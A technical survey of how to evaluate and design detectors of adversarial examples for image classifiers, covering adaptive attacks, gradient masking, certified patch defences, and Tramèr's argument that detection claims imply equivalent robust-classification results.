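| AT-MaxMA: classifier trained on attacks, no detector | – | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% |

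An attacker who takes PAD-SMA's detector into account succeeds 94.56% of the time. The defence looks excellent against an oblivious attacker, and the success rate was also below 16.55% in earlier tests with 15 gradient-based attacks.

PAD-SMA still makes attacks harder. The median successful attack has to change 13 features, compared with four for the ordinary classifier. The four detectors that aren't trained on attacks leave the median at four, so they barely limit an adaptive attacker. AT-MaxMA raises the median to 30 without a detector, which suggests that much of PAD-SMA's benefit comes from training on attacks. Both PAD-SMA and AT-MaxMA also wrongly label about 10% of harmless apps as malicious, compared with 3% for the ordinary classifier.

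These figures may be too high for real malware because the researchers changed lists of features and relied on an approximate method to turn them back into apps. Dyrmishi and colleagues found with Windows malware that a valid-looking set of features doesn't guarantee that a working program exists.

### Signs of a weak test

An attacker with more knowledge or a larger budget can also use the weaker attacker's inputs. If a defence appears more robust against the stronger attacker, that attacker's search has failed. Similar results for both are also suspicious. For one of the thirteen defences, which mixes each image with others before classifying it, the designers' adaptive attack did little better than an oblivious one. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the defended model's accuracy from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same model without the defence.

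A tester can also check the test itself by giving the attacker a very large budget. One classifier had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. That budget lets an attacker turn every image the same shade of grey, so no classifier could do better than guessing. A detector could reject a grey image, so testing a detector this way requires a budget of 1, which lets the attacker replace a picture of a cat with a normal picture of a truck. The detector should accept most such pictures, and the classifier should answer "truck". If the attack still often fails, the test has a fault.

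Some defences produce gradients that carry no useful information, which is called gradient masking. Rounding colours does this, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero. One of the thirteen defences deliberately masked its gradients by making the network's output jump after tiny changes to the image. The designers reported 50% accuracy under attack for a version also trained on adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16% by averaging the network's behaviour over 20,000 small random changes at each step of their attack. Replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation can also help an attacker, as can using an attack that needs only the system's outputs.

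Attacks may also stop too early. Another defence kept 48% accuracy in its original evaluation, which used a ten-step attack. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 26% by tripling the step size, then to 10% by running 250 steps. Repeating the attack three times reduced it to 7%, and a different attack on the remaining images reduced it to zero. When a test uses several attacks, the tester should count an image as unprotected if any of them succeeds. For example, if one attack works on the first 60 of 100 images and another works on the last 60, each has a 60% success rate, but together they break all 100.

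Vashagh and Razavi-Far recommend attacking each detector directly, checking that the altered inputs stay within the stated limits, and reporting how often the attack succeeds.

A detection result with no stated false-positive rate is also hard to interpret. Many papers report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher detector score than a randomly chosen normal input. Suppose one detector scores 80% of attacks above every normal input and can't distinguish the other 20% from normal inputs. A second detector scores all attacks above 90% of normal inputs but below the other 10%. Both have an AUC of 0.9. The first can catch 80% of attacks with no false alarms, while the second catches nothing unless its false-positive rate is at least 10%. Carlini and Wagner advise reporting, at a minimum, the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

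A test with none of these faults can still miss a successful attack, as it did for the defence with a detector for each class. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. Stopping a list of known attacks is therefore only a first check. Later theoretical work helps explain why such failures are common.

### Automating the search

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each has to suit a particular defence. Standard attack programs often can't be applied directly to a system with a detector. AI agents may make automation possible, since they can read a defence's code and write an attack for it.

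*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 51 real implementations of defences and 24 simplified ones from a training course. Some of the defences correct or clean up images, while others detect attacks. An agent succeeded against a defence if it reduced the defence's accuracy to less than half its original level. The highest success rates were about 21% on the real defences and 75% on the simplified ones, achieved by two different models.

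Most failures came before the attack itself. The agent that did best on the real defences got 31 of the 51 running in the required form, obtained gradients from 22 and broke 11. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written with an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have.

The evaluation used models from early 2025, so its results are a poor guide to what current agents can do. The best agents it tested could already attack a defence for a few dollars. A tester can automatically check whether an attack succeeded by confirming that the altered images stay within the budget and defeat the defence.

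## Designing detectors that leave the attacker less room

Most of the detectors in these tests looked for traces that existing attacks happened to leave, such as altered border pixels or abnormally high confidence. An adaptive attacker could avoid leaving the trace and still fool the classifier. Other designers have started from the inputs that a detector lets through. Some try to ensure that those inputs do no harm, some train the detector on attacks built to pass it, and others prove that no attack of a stated kind can pass.

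### Making undetected inputs harmless

*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector meant to accept an image only if it looks like the class the classifier predicts. Suppose an attacker starts with a picture of a 4 and wants the classifier to answer "3". To get past the detector, the attacker should have to change the picture until people also read it as a 3. Qin and colleagues call such an attack deflected. The classifier hasn't made a mistake, since people give the same answer.

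Their classifier is a capsule network. For each class, the last layer of an ordinary network gives a single score, while that of a capsule network gives a short list of numbers called a capsule. The overall size of the list serves as the class's score, and the pattern of numbers describes how the object appears, including its pose. Further capsules describe the background. A second network redraws the image from the winning class's capsule and the background capsules. In the version for house numbers, the layer has 25 capsules of four numbers each, so the second network works from at most 100 numbers, too few to reproduce every detail of an image made of 3,072.

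The detector compares the input with the redrawing in three ways and rejects the input if any check fails:

- The redrawing must be close to the input in ℓ2 distance.
- The redrawing from the winning class must be closer to the input than a redrawing from any other class.
- The classifier must give the redrawing the same label as the input.

If an attacker makes invisible changes to a 4 so that the network classifies it as a 3, the network's reconstruction of the image is often blurry or still looks like a 4, so it tends to fail at least one check. The last check works only because Qin and colleagues trained the network to give reconstructions the same label as the originals. Without that training, the check rejected 33.46% of normal CIFAR-10 images.

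They tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a false-positive rate of 5%. Each step of their adaptive attack first pushed the classifier towards the target label and then tried to pass the detector's checks. Of these attacks, 28.9% fooled the classifier and passed the detector, compared with about 98% for two earlier detectors. However, much of the protection came from the classifier. Only 46.8% of the attacks produced the target label, and the detector accepted about 62% of those.

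Surprisingly, a classifier with no training on attacks resisted more than half of them, which may be partly because the attack's search was weak. The attack had no gross fault, since it always fooled the classifier once the budget exceeded 50/255. But it balanced the checks with fixed weights, and the second check's weight was set to zero because a nonzero weight made the attack less successful. The selective and orthogonal methods that Bryniarski and colleagues introduced a year later would be a harder test.

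Qin and colleagues asked people to label 1,500 images based on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, to find out whether undetected attacks were harmless. Five people labelled each image. The attacks had a budget of 16/255. All five people chose the attacker's target digit for 69.7% of the black-box attacks that had fooled the classifier and passed the detector, compared with 14.3% of attacks on an ordinary network.

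The share of undetected attacks that looked like their target class was lower for white-box attacks, so an attacker who knows the system well can find more that don't look like the target. Deflection also worked less well on CIFAR-10. Qin and colleagues found a convincing example for every class when they raised the perturbation budget to 25/255, but undetected attacks did not reliably look like the target.

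### When a deflected input is still an attack

A standard test would count a deflected image as a failure, because it compares the classifier's answer with the original label. If five people read the altered 4 as a 3, the original label no longer applies and 3 is the correct answer. In a real system, though, whether the attacker has failed depends on the action space. The table covers the five action spaces that Gilmer and colleagues describe, assuming that the undetected input looks to people like the class the attacker wanted.

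| Action space | Example | Does the attack still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A subtly altered photograph | No, because people can see the change |
| Content-preserving perturbation | An illegal boxing stream | No, because viewers can no longer watch the match |
| Non-suspicious input | A disguise at a guarded entrance | Yes, if the disguise looks like someone who isn't banned |
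| Content-constrained input | Malware | Yes, if the program still does its damage |
| Unconstrained input | A photo held up to a stolen phone | Yes, because a convincing picture of the owner is what the thief needs |

Deflection helps when the attacker has to preserve what the original input showed, but not when the attacker wants a good imitation of another class. A malware detector that checks only whether a program looks harmless can accept one that still deletes files.

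### Training on attacks aimed at the detector

Defenders can also train a detector on the attacks that an adaptive attacker would use. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained detectors this way. For comparison, the table includes two detectors from 2026, *USAD* and *GeoDetect*, which rely on statistics chosen in advance. It shows how each detector performed when the attacker targeted it. The measures in the last column differ between rows, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

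| Detector | Images | ℓ∞ budget | False-positive rate | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector retrained on attacks (2024) | CIFAR-10, SVHN, 50 ImageNet classes | 16/255 | 5% | 0% to 6% of attacks succeed |
| Verifier trained on attacks (November 2026) | CIFAR-10, SVHN, STL-10 | 8/255 | About 5% | Accepts 51% to 57% of attacks that fool the classifier |
| Statistics of a batch (June 2026) | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 5% of batches | Flags 82% of batches of ten |
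| Distance from normal images (July 2026) | Flickr30k, COCO | 8/255 | Not stated | AUC from 0.32 to 0.95 |

Lapid and colleagues began with detectors trained on ordinary PGD attacks, which ignore the detector. The detectors caught these attacks almost perfectly but failed against the selective and orthogonal methods, which succeeded between 84% and 99% of the time on average, depending on the images. The AUC of most detectors fell close to 0, well below the 0.5 of random guessing, which means they scored the attack images as more normal than almost all of the normal ones.

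They then retrained the detectors with a method called RADAR. For each batch of normal images, they used the orthogonal method to attack the classifier and the current detector together, then trained the detector to separate the attacked images from an equal number of normal ones. They repeated this over 20 passes through the data, so the attacks changed as the detector did. The classifier stayed the same and kept its accuracy, although at this false-positive rate the system would still reject 5% of normal images.

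The near-zero success rates in the table are probably too low. Attacks generally succeeded less often as the budget grew, and at some budgets the rate reached 17%. Since a larger budget cannot make an attacker weaker, the search must have missed available attacks.

The step size may be one reason. Each step was 0.03, nearly half the total budget of 0.063, and the orthogonal method keeps the other score steady only when steps are small. Lapid and colleagues also found that the attacker's loss stopped falling after a few steps and stayed high. They took this as a sign of robustness, but gradient masking can produce the same pattern.

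### A second classifier that checks the first

The second classifier in Vashagh and Razavi-Far's system, which they call a verifier, starts as a copy of the main classifier, which then stays fixed. For each training image with correct label y, the researchers choose a wrong label r and search within the budget for an image that minimises:

classifier's loss for r − verifier's loss for y + 0.05 × distance from genuine images of r

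The first part is low when the classifier labels the image r, and the second is low when the verifier fails to recognise it as y. The third is low when values inside the classifier are close to those that genuine images of r usually produce, which the researchers call the signature of r. An image with a low total comes close to meeting all three conditions, and the verifier is then trained to label it y.

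Training on these attacks accounts for nearly all of the benefit. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, removing it raised the share of attacks that the verifier accepted from 53.8% to 99.8%. The signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on normal images but made it slightly worse at detection. On CIFAR-10, it accepted 57% of attacks with them and 51% without them.

Because the verifier learns to recover the original label, it is in effect a classifier trained to be robust. It labels 85.7% of normal CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.4% for the main classifier. The system keeps the more accurate classifier's answers only when the more robust one supports them.

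The protection is still limited. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the verifier caught only 22% of the attacks on CIFAR-10. When the attacks used an ℓ2 budget of 3 instead, it accepted about 96% of them on CIFAR-10 and 95% on SVHN. That budget is six times the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10. The verifier accepted 38% of ℓ2 attacks on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. STL-10 images are larger, so the same budget allows less change per pixel, which may explain the lower rate.

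These attacks seem stronger than those against RADAR. Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran three ℓ∞ methods for 80 steps each, including two that were not used to train the verifier, and got nearly the same result from all three. But the methods are closely related, and one of them finishes with the same kind of steps as another. Each attack also targeted only one wrong label. An attacker who would accept any wrong label could try all nine and submit whichever image passes, so the share of images that the verifier fails to protect is probably higher than 57%.

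### Statistics chosen in advance

*USAD* compares a batch of recent inputs with a set of normal images. It measures how widely the classifier's internal values vary across the batch, and how much they change when it adds random noise to each image. To set the threshold, it repeatedly shuffles the batch together with the normal images and recalculates the result. This keeps false alarms to at most 5% of entirely normal batches. One million normal inputs in batches of ten would give up to 5,000 false alarms.

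Each measure alone was weak against an attacker who targeted it. With batches of ten, the first flagged every batch of ordinary PGD attacks but only 19% of batches from an attacker who targeted it. The second measure's detection rate fell from 49% to 39%. Combined, they flagged 82% of batches from an attacker who targeted both, and almost all batches of 20 or more. Besides lacking an adjustable weight, the attack had only half the usual budget for CIFAR-10, and a larger budget makes it easier for an adaptive attacker to evade detection.

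An attacker can also hide adversarial images among those of honest users. In batches of 50, the test flagged 90% of batches that contained 20 ordinary PGD attacks, but only 35% of those that contained ten. An attacker who needs just one image to get through could be flagged much less often. When the test does flag a batch, the defender knows only that something in it looks wrong, and the cause may be a harmless change in what users send.

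*GeoDetect* protects models such as CLIP, which match pictures with text. It measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of randomly chosen normal images, on the theory that attacks push images away from the region normal ones occupy. One version uses the average distance to the ten nearest neighbours. Its AUC was above 0.99 against ordinary attacks on CLIP, but adaptive attacks reduced this to between 0.60 and 0.74. For two other models, tested on the Flickr30k collection of captioned photographs, it fell to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

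A second version, which looks at how quickly the distances to neighbours grow, held up better in most cases, but some of its best results are suspicious. For one kind of attack, its AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.90 when the attacker accounted for the detector. Since the ordinary attack did better, the adaptive search probably failed, although the detector's settings also differed slightly between the two tests. Both searches gave the detector's score a fixed weight of 0.1.

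### Proving that no patch can pass

All of these results depend on how well somebody searched for an attack. A certified defence removes that dependence by proving that no attack within stated limits can succeed on a given input. Such proofs are easiest when the attacker can change only part of the input. In a patch attack, such as a sticker on a road sign, the attacker can change the pixels inside one small area however they like, but none outside it. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) found that simple white-box attacks broke most existing defences against patches, and proposed the first certified one.

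In *Minority Reports Defense*, McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) attacked an undefended classifier of handwritten digits. With a patch of 6 by 6 pixels, about 5% of the image, they could force a chosen wrong label on 45% of the images. With an 8 by 8 patch, they could do so on 80%.

Their defence covers part of the image with a grey square, or mask, and classifies what remains. A mask that hides the whole patch also hides everything the attacker did. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the system tries masks in many positions, chosen so that at least one covers any allowed patch. In its simplest form, the detector's rule is:

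reject x′ if f(x′ with mask m) ≠ f(x′) for any mask m

An image x with correct label y has a certificate if the classifier gives the right answer under every mask:

f(x with mask m) = y for every mask m

The proof takes three steps. Suppose an attacker adds a patch to x, giving x′, and let m be a mask that hides the patch.

1. The two images differ only where the mask covers them, so they look identical under m.
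2. The classifier labels x correctly under m, so it also gives x′ the label y under m.
3. If the attack works, the classifier gives the uncovered x′ some other label. The two answers disagree, and the detector rejects x′.

For an image with a certificate, M(x) and U(x) therefore have no members in common, even if the attacker knows everything about the system and has unlimited computing power.

The proof assumes that the classifier labels the original image correctly wherever the mask is placed. Suppose it labels a cat as a dog whenever a mask hides the ears. An attacker can put the patch over the ears and design it so that the classifier outputs "dog" for the unmasked image and with any mask that doesn't fully hide the patch. A mask that does hide the patch also hides the ears, so the classifier outputs "dog" there too. All the outputs agree, so the detector accepts the image.

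A defender can check this assumption on labelled test images but not on new, unlabelled inputs. The results therefore give the share of test images with a certificate. To raise that share, McCoyd and colleagues trained their classifier on images with randomly placed squares missing.

### Choosing the masks

Larger masks reduce computation because fewer are needed, but each hides more of the image. A mask of width w can cover a patch of width p in w − p + 1 positions, so neighbouring masks can start up to that many pixels apart. For images of digits 28 pixels wide and a patch of width 5, masks of width 7 can start three pixels apart, which requires eight positions in each direction, or 64 masks. Masks of width 14 need only three positions in each direction, or nine masks, but each hides a quarter of the image. *CertMask* (2025) treats mask placement as a geometry problem and constructs sets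 of masks that provably cover every allowed patch while controlling how much the masks overlap.

McCoyd and colleagues used far more masks than the minimum, moving a 7 by 7 mask one pixel at a time to make 484 masked copies of each digit. Away from the edges, any 5 by 5 patch is completely hidden by a 3 by 3 block of neighbouring masks. Each block counts as a vote for a class only if all nine of its masked copies get the same answer. The system raises an alarm if different blocks vote for different classes, and if only one class receives votes, it returns that class.

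When the block that hides the patch votes for the correct class, the attacker either causes a vote for another class, which sets off the alarm, or leaves the correct answer in place. Requiring nine answers to agree also reduces false alarms, because a single mistake under one mask no longer counts.

### How many images have a certificate

*PatchCleanser* (2021) tested this type of detector on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a patch covering 2% of the pixels. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, that is a square about 32 pixels wide. Up to 74.3% of the test images had a certificate, so robust risk with detection is at most 25.7% for this kind of attack.

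PatchCleanser's own defence tries to recover the correct label without ever rejecting an image. When it and the detector both labelled about 84% of unaltered images correctly, both certified about 60%. At that setting, the defender could get a label for every image while certifying about as many images. Rejections can be a problem because an attacker can force the detector to reject every time by adding a patch that causes a disagreement.

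Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* that the leading certified detectors left about one in four ImageNet images without a certificate. Real patch attacks evaded the detectors on the vast majority of those images, so a missing certificate usually indicated a real vulnerability.

Another gap in some earlier methods was that they guaranteed detection only for patches that changed the classifier's answer. An attacker may want to keep an answer that is already wrong. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a classifier that misreads a cliff warning sign as a sign lifting restrictions. Without a patch, the detector raises an alarm, but an attacker could add a patch that stops the alarm and leaves the wrong answer in place.

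The HiCert detector can certify an image even if the classifier is wrong under some masks, as long as its confidence in those wrong answers is low. HiCert rejects an input if any masked version gets a different label from the full image or a low-confidence label. Suppose a patch makes the classifier label a certified image of a cat "dog", and consider the mask that hides the patch. If the classifier outputs any other label under that mask, the labels disagree and HiCert rejects the input. If it outputs "dog", it must also do so for the original image under that mask, where certification requires wrong answers to have low confidence, so HiCert still rejects the input.

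With HiCert and a 2% patch on ImageNet, the share of images that the classifier labelled correctly with a certificate was 0.1 percentage points below the share that it labelled correctly overall. The gap was 9.1 points for the best earlier method.

However, this measure leaves out false alarms, so a detector that rejected everything would have no gap. If the classifier labels an unaltered image of a cat correctly but predicts "dog" under one mask, HiCert can certify the image but also rejects it, because the predictions differ. Robust risk with detection counts that rejection as a failure. Zhou and colleagues accept extra false alarms in exchange for safety, which makes sense at a checkpoint where staff can search a bag.

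A certificate also covers only the patches the designer allowed for. A proof for a 5 by 5 patch does not cover a 6 by 6 patch, or two patches too far apart for a single mask to hide. McCoyd and colleagues' method can handle other shapes if the designer knows them in advance, while *CertMask* leaves patches of unknown size to future work. The certificate does not cover a faint change spread across the whole image either, because a mask would have to hide the whole picture to hide the change. A guarantee for an ℓ∞ budget therefore needs a different kind of proof.

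## Checking a detection claim against results on robust classification

Most detectors come without a certificate, so the evidence for a designer's claim is only as strong as the attacks used to test it. Tramèr found a way to judge such claims without building an attack. Suppose one team reports a classifier that labels 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under any ℓ∞ change of up to 4/255, and another reports a detector that protects 90% of images up to 8/255. Tramèr proved that these claims are equivalent, apart from the computing time involved. Most researchers would doubt the classifier, because in 2022 the best one trained without extra data reached about 79%. They have the same reason to doubt the detector, though it might seem more believable because researchers expected detection to be easier.

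### From a detector to a classifier

Let D be a classifier and detector working together, so that D either labels an input or rejects it. Suppose D's robust risk with detection at distance ε is β. Tramèr uses D to build a classifier C that never rejects. Given an input z, which may be an attack, C follows these steps:

1. Run D on z. If D accepts z, return D's label.
2. If D rejects z, search all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that D accepts, and return D's label for that input.
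3. If D rejects all of them, return a random label.

The theorem states that C mislabels some input within ε/2 for at most a share β of images. The proof shows that C can fail on an image only if D fails on it too. Take an image x, and suppose C gives the wrong label to some z within ε/2 of x. This can happen in three ways:

- D accepts z and mislabels it. Then z is an undetected attack within ε of x.
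- D rejects z, and C takes a wrong label from another input, z′. The distance from x to z′ is at most the distance from x to z plus the distance from z to z′, or ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. So z′ is an undetected attack within ε of x.
- D rejects everything within ε/2 of z, and C guesses wrongly. But x is itself within ε/2 of z, so D rejects the unaltered image.

Robust risk with detection counts each of these as a failure of D. The last case counts only because the definition penalises rejecting a clean image. On clean images, C is at least as accurate as D, because it copies every label that D gives.

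An example with inputs along a line shows why the distance halves. A picture of a cat is at 0, and ε is 8. D labels everything from 0 to 3 "cat", rejects everything from 3 to 8, and labels everything beyond 8 "dog". If an attacker moves the picture to 4, D rejects it, and C searches from 0 to 8. Every accepted input in that range is labelled "cat", so C answers correctly. If the attacker moves the picture to 6, C searches from 2 to 10 and may find an input labelled "dog" first.

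Error-correcting codes involve the same factor of two. A sender can protect a bit by repeating it three times, as 000 or 111. If noise flips one or two digits of 000, the receiver gets something like 001 or 110. Neither is a valid message, so the receiver knows there was an error. The receiver corrects it by picking the nearest valid message, which works for 001 but turns 110 into 111. The code can therefore detect two errors but correct only one. In Tramèr's version, normal images are the valid messages and the attacker supplies the noise.

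C is far too slow to use. If ε is 8/255, C may have to search all the images within 4/255 of a CIFAR-10 input, and there are about 10²⁹³¹ of them. But C needs no more training data than D, because it runs D unchanged.

Some known limits on robust classifiers therefore apply to detectors too. Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for certain tasks, any classifier with high accuracy on normal inputs has a robust risk of at least some β at distance ε. It follows that, for these tasks, any detector with the same accuracy on normal inputs has a robust risk with detection of at least β at distance 2ε. (Tramèr's text has ε/2 here, but the theorem gives 2ε.) Limits that hold only for fast classifiers don't carry over, because C is slow.

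### From a classifier to a detector

Conversely, any classifier with robust risk β at distance ε/2 can be turned into a detector whose robust risk with detection at distance ε is at most β. The detector rejects an input z if any input within ε/2 of z gets a different label from z, and otherwise returns the classifier's label for z.

To prove this, take an image x for which the classifier is correct everywhere within ε/2. The detector accepts x, since no input within ε/2 of x gets a different label. Now suppose the detector accepts some z within ε of x and gives it the wrong label. The classifier must then give that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of z. The midpoint between x and z is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier mislabels it, which contradicts the assumption about x.

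If this detector were built from the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier, it would cover attacks up to 16/255, but it would also reject the 18% of normal images that the classifier classifies correctly only when they are unaltered.

Tramèr states the reverse result for any measure of distance, but the proof requires a midpoint between two inputs. Averaging two images gives a midpoint under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances if pixels can take any value. Two strings that differ in three places have no midpoint, since any string between them is one change from one and two changes from the other.

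The three-digit code shows how the result can then fail. A classifier that goes by the majority of digits still classifies 000 correctly after any one digit changes. With ε = 3, the detector built from it searches within a distance of 1.5, so it checks only strings up to one change away. It accepts 111 because all of those strings have a majority of 1s, even though 111 is three changes from 000 and so within ε. The step from detector to classifier needs no midpoint, so it still works for strings.

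Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) turned the reverse construction into a working defence in *Two Heads are Better than One*. They used PGD instead of an exhaustive search to look for a nearby input with a different label, and they searched within ε/4 instead of ε/2. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, an ordinary robustly trained classifier kept 44.8% accuracy under attack, and adding this detector raised that to 63.4%.

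The size of this gain is uncertain. In a separate comparison of attacks, Palumbo and colleagues report that a robustly trained model with rejection scored 59.2% under a standard set of attacks that ignored the detector, but only 45.8% under an attack designed for the detector.

### The checking procedure

Tramèr's theorem means that nobody should expect a detector to do better at distance ε than the best possible classifier, however slow, does at ε/2. To compare a published claim with known classifiers, a reader needs the detector's false-positive and false-negative rates at the same threshold, and the classifier's error on clean images. Then:

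robust risk with detection ≤ false-positive rate + false-negative rate + clean error

Subtracting this sum from 100% gives the accuracy the designers claim at distance ε. The reader then looks up the accuracy of the best robust classifier at distance ε/2, for the same images and type of distance. If the claimed accuracy is higher, the designers have either made a breakthrough in robust classification or overestimated their detector.

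Raghuram and colleagues reported in 2021 that their CIFAR-10 detector had a clean error of 5%, a false-negative rate of 19% and a false-positive rate of 20%. These add up to 44%, so the claimed robust accuracy is at least 56%. The attacks had an ℓ2 budget of 4. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached only 10% robust accuracy at a budget of 2. Raghuram and colleagues used an adaptive attack, but it was probably far from the strongest one available.

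The sum can count an image twice, for instance if the classifier mislabels the clean version and the detector also rejects it. The designers' claim may therefore be stronger than the sum suggests. The calculation also treats the measured false-negative rate as the worst case, even if the designers tested only a few fixed attacks. Readers can't do the calculation if a paper reports only an AUC.

The same procedure casts doubt on the results reported for RADAR, Lapid and colleagues' retrained detector. Its error rates of 6% and 5% at 16/255 imply a classifier with robust accuracy above today's record of 75.28% at 8/255, unless the original classifier's clean error was above 13.7%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier passes the check easily, because its three error rates add up to about 69% and so imply a robust accuracy of only about 31%.

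### Fourteen detectors compared with newer classifiers

Tramèr applied the procedure to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied a classifier more robust than any then known, though none of the designers had claimed a breakthrough in robust classification. Most of them had tested only fixed attacks and concluded that their detector would stop all attacks.

Classifiers have improved since then, so some of these claims may now be less surprising. RobustBench, the public leaderboard behind Bunzel's data, is the usual source for current results. It tests models with a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks and also accepts results from adaptive attacks. Besides the 75.28% record, Bunzel's July 2026 survey reports robust accuracies of 87.28% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and 62.12% on ImageNet at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

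All three records come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which modified the leading models by replacing internal values close to the average with the average. This blocks small variations that an attacker could use, and it raised the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ record from 73.71%. The replacement also makes gradients zero for the blocked values, so gradient masking may account for part of the improvement.

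*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) did considerably better on ImageNet by training a model with a billion parameters on more than a billion web images. The model reached a robust accuracy of 71.0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and 70.4% at an ℓ2 budget of 2.

Most of these records use different perturbation budgets from those needed to check the 14 detectors. They still help because a classifier's robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. A record at a smaller budget is therefore an upper limit on the best known result at the budget needed, and a record at a larger budget is a lower limit. The table lists all 16 claims because two of the detectors appear twice.

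| Images | Detector's budget ε | Claimed accuracy | Best classifier at ε/2 in Tramèr's survey | Best known at ε/2 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% | No newer figure |
| MNIST | ℓ2 4.2 | 99% | 72% | No newer figure |
| MNIST | ℓ2 8.9 | 74% | 0% | No newer figure |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 1.7 | 90% | 66% | At most 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 2.7 | 43% | 36% | At most 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 2.9 | 75% | 30% | At most 87.3% |
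| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 4.0 | 56% | 10% | At most 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 4/255 | 96% | 85% | At most 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% | At least 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% | At most 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 26/255 | 80% | 44% | At most 75.3% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 1.0 | 67% | 54% | At least 70.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ 2/255 | 68% | 55% | At least 71.0% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ 2/255 | 30% | 55% | At least 71.0% |
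| ImageNet | ℓ∞ 10/255 | 76% | 30% | At most 71.0% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ 26/255 | 7% | 5% | At most 71.0% |

The limit of 95.7% comes from clean accuracy, because no robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's data labels more than 95.7% of unaltered images correctly.

Two verdicts change, because the ImageNet claims of 67% and 68% are no longer better than the best known classifier. One of those two detectors also has a 96% claim on CIFAR-10 that is still above the limit, so only the other is removed from Tramèr's list of 12. Six of the remaining 11 still imply a classifier more robust than any known. One of the six is Raghuram and colleagues' detector, whose MNIST budget of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could replace one digit with another. The newer figures aren't enough to judge the last five.

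The comparison on ImageNet isn't quite fair, because Wang and colleagues used about a thousand times as many images as the standard training set contains. A strict test would compare the detector with a classifier trained on the same data. The leading model trained on standard ImageNet has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% accuracy at 4/255. Its accuracy at 1/255 is between these two figures, so it may or may not exceed the claimed 68%.

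A detection claim can be wrong even if it no longer looks surprising. He et al. (2017) had already evaded feature squeezing, the detector that came off the list, on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Certified detectors for ℓ∞ budgets

Certified defences are a useful test of whether detection really covers about twice the distance, because weak attacks can't inflate their results. In *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, Sheikholeslami et al. (2021) trained a classifier with an extra "abstain" class. The system rejects an input when this class scores highest.

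For an image x with correct label y, a certificate has to show that no allowed input x′ gets any wrong label k. Writing s for the network's scores and a for the abstain class, the condition is:

max(s_y(x′) − s_k(x′), s_a(x′) − s_k(x′)) ≥ 0 for every x′ ∈ A(x) and every k ≠ y

In words, either the correct class or the abstain class always scores at least as high as each wrong class. To cover every allowed input at once, the researchers use interval bound propagation, which computes the range of values each part of the network could take. Suppose one pixel can vary from 0.4 to 0.6 and another from 0.1 to 0.3, and the network computes twice the first minus the second. The result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives ranges for the final scores.

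The ranges always contain the true values, so a certificate based on them is valid. However, they can be much too wide, because the method ignores how the values are related. For example, if two parts of the network both copy the first pixel, their difference is always zero, but the method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. As a result, some safe images get no certificate.

Tramèr compared this detector with a leading certified classifier at half the distance:

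| Detector's ℓ∞ budget | Certified detector | Certified classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The close match fits the theorem well, but it covers only two budgets on one set of images. Both results are also far below what uncertified classifiers achieve in tests. At 8/255, Sheikholeslami et al. report an error of 55.6% on unaltered images, so the system is right about fewer than half of them even without an attack.

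In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023) improved certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 5% by using several abstain classes. Different attacks on the same image can then fall into different abstain classes, so no single class has to score higher than the wrong label every time. Their method takes the differences between these classes' scores and the wrong label's score, and looks for a weighted average of them that never falls below zero. For example, if one difference is 0.5 + u and another is 0.5 − u, with u anywhere from −1 to 1, either can be negative, but their average is always 0.5, so at least one must be positive.

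Adding more abstain classes did not help at first, because the network assigned all the attacks to a few of them. Baharlouei and colleagues had to add a training term that spreads attacks across the classes. The improvement may put certified detection slightly ahead of the 39% in the table, but certified classifiers may also have improved since then.

### Could slow classifiers be better?

Tramèr's argument against the 12 detectors assumes that a slow robust classifier is about as hard to build as a fast one. If unlimited computing time made robust classification easy, a detector's claimed results could imply an excellent slow classifier without giving any reason to doubt them.

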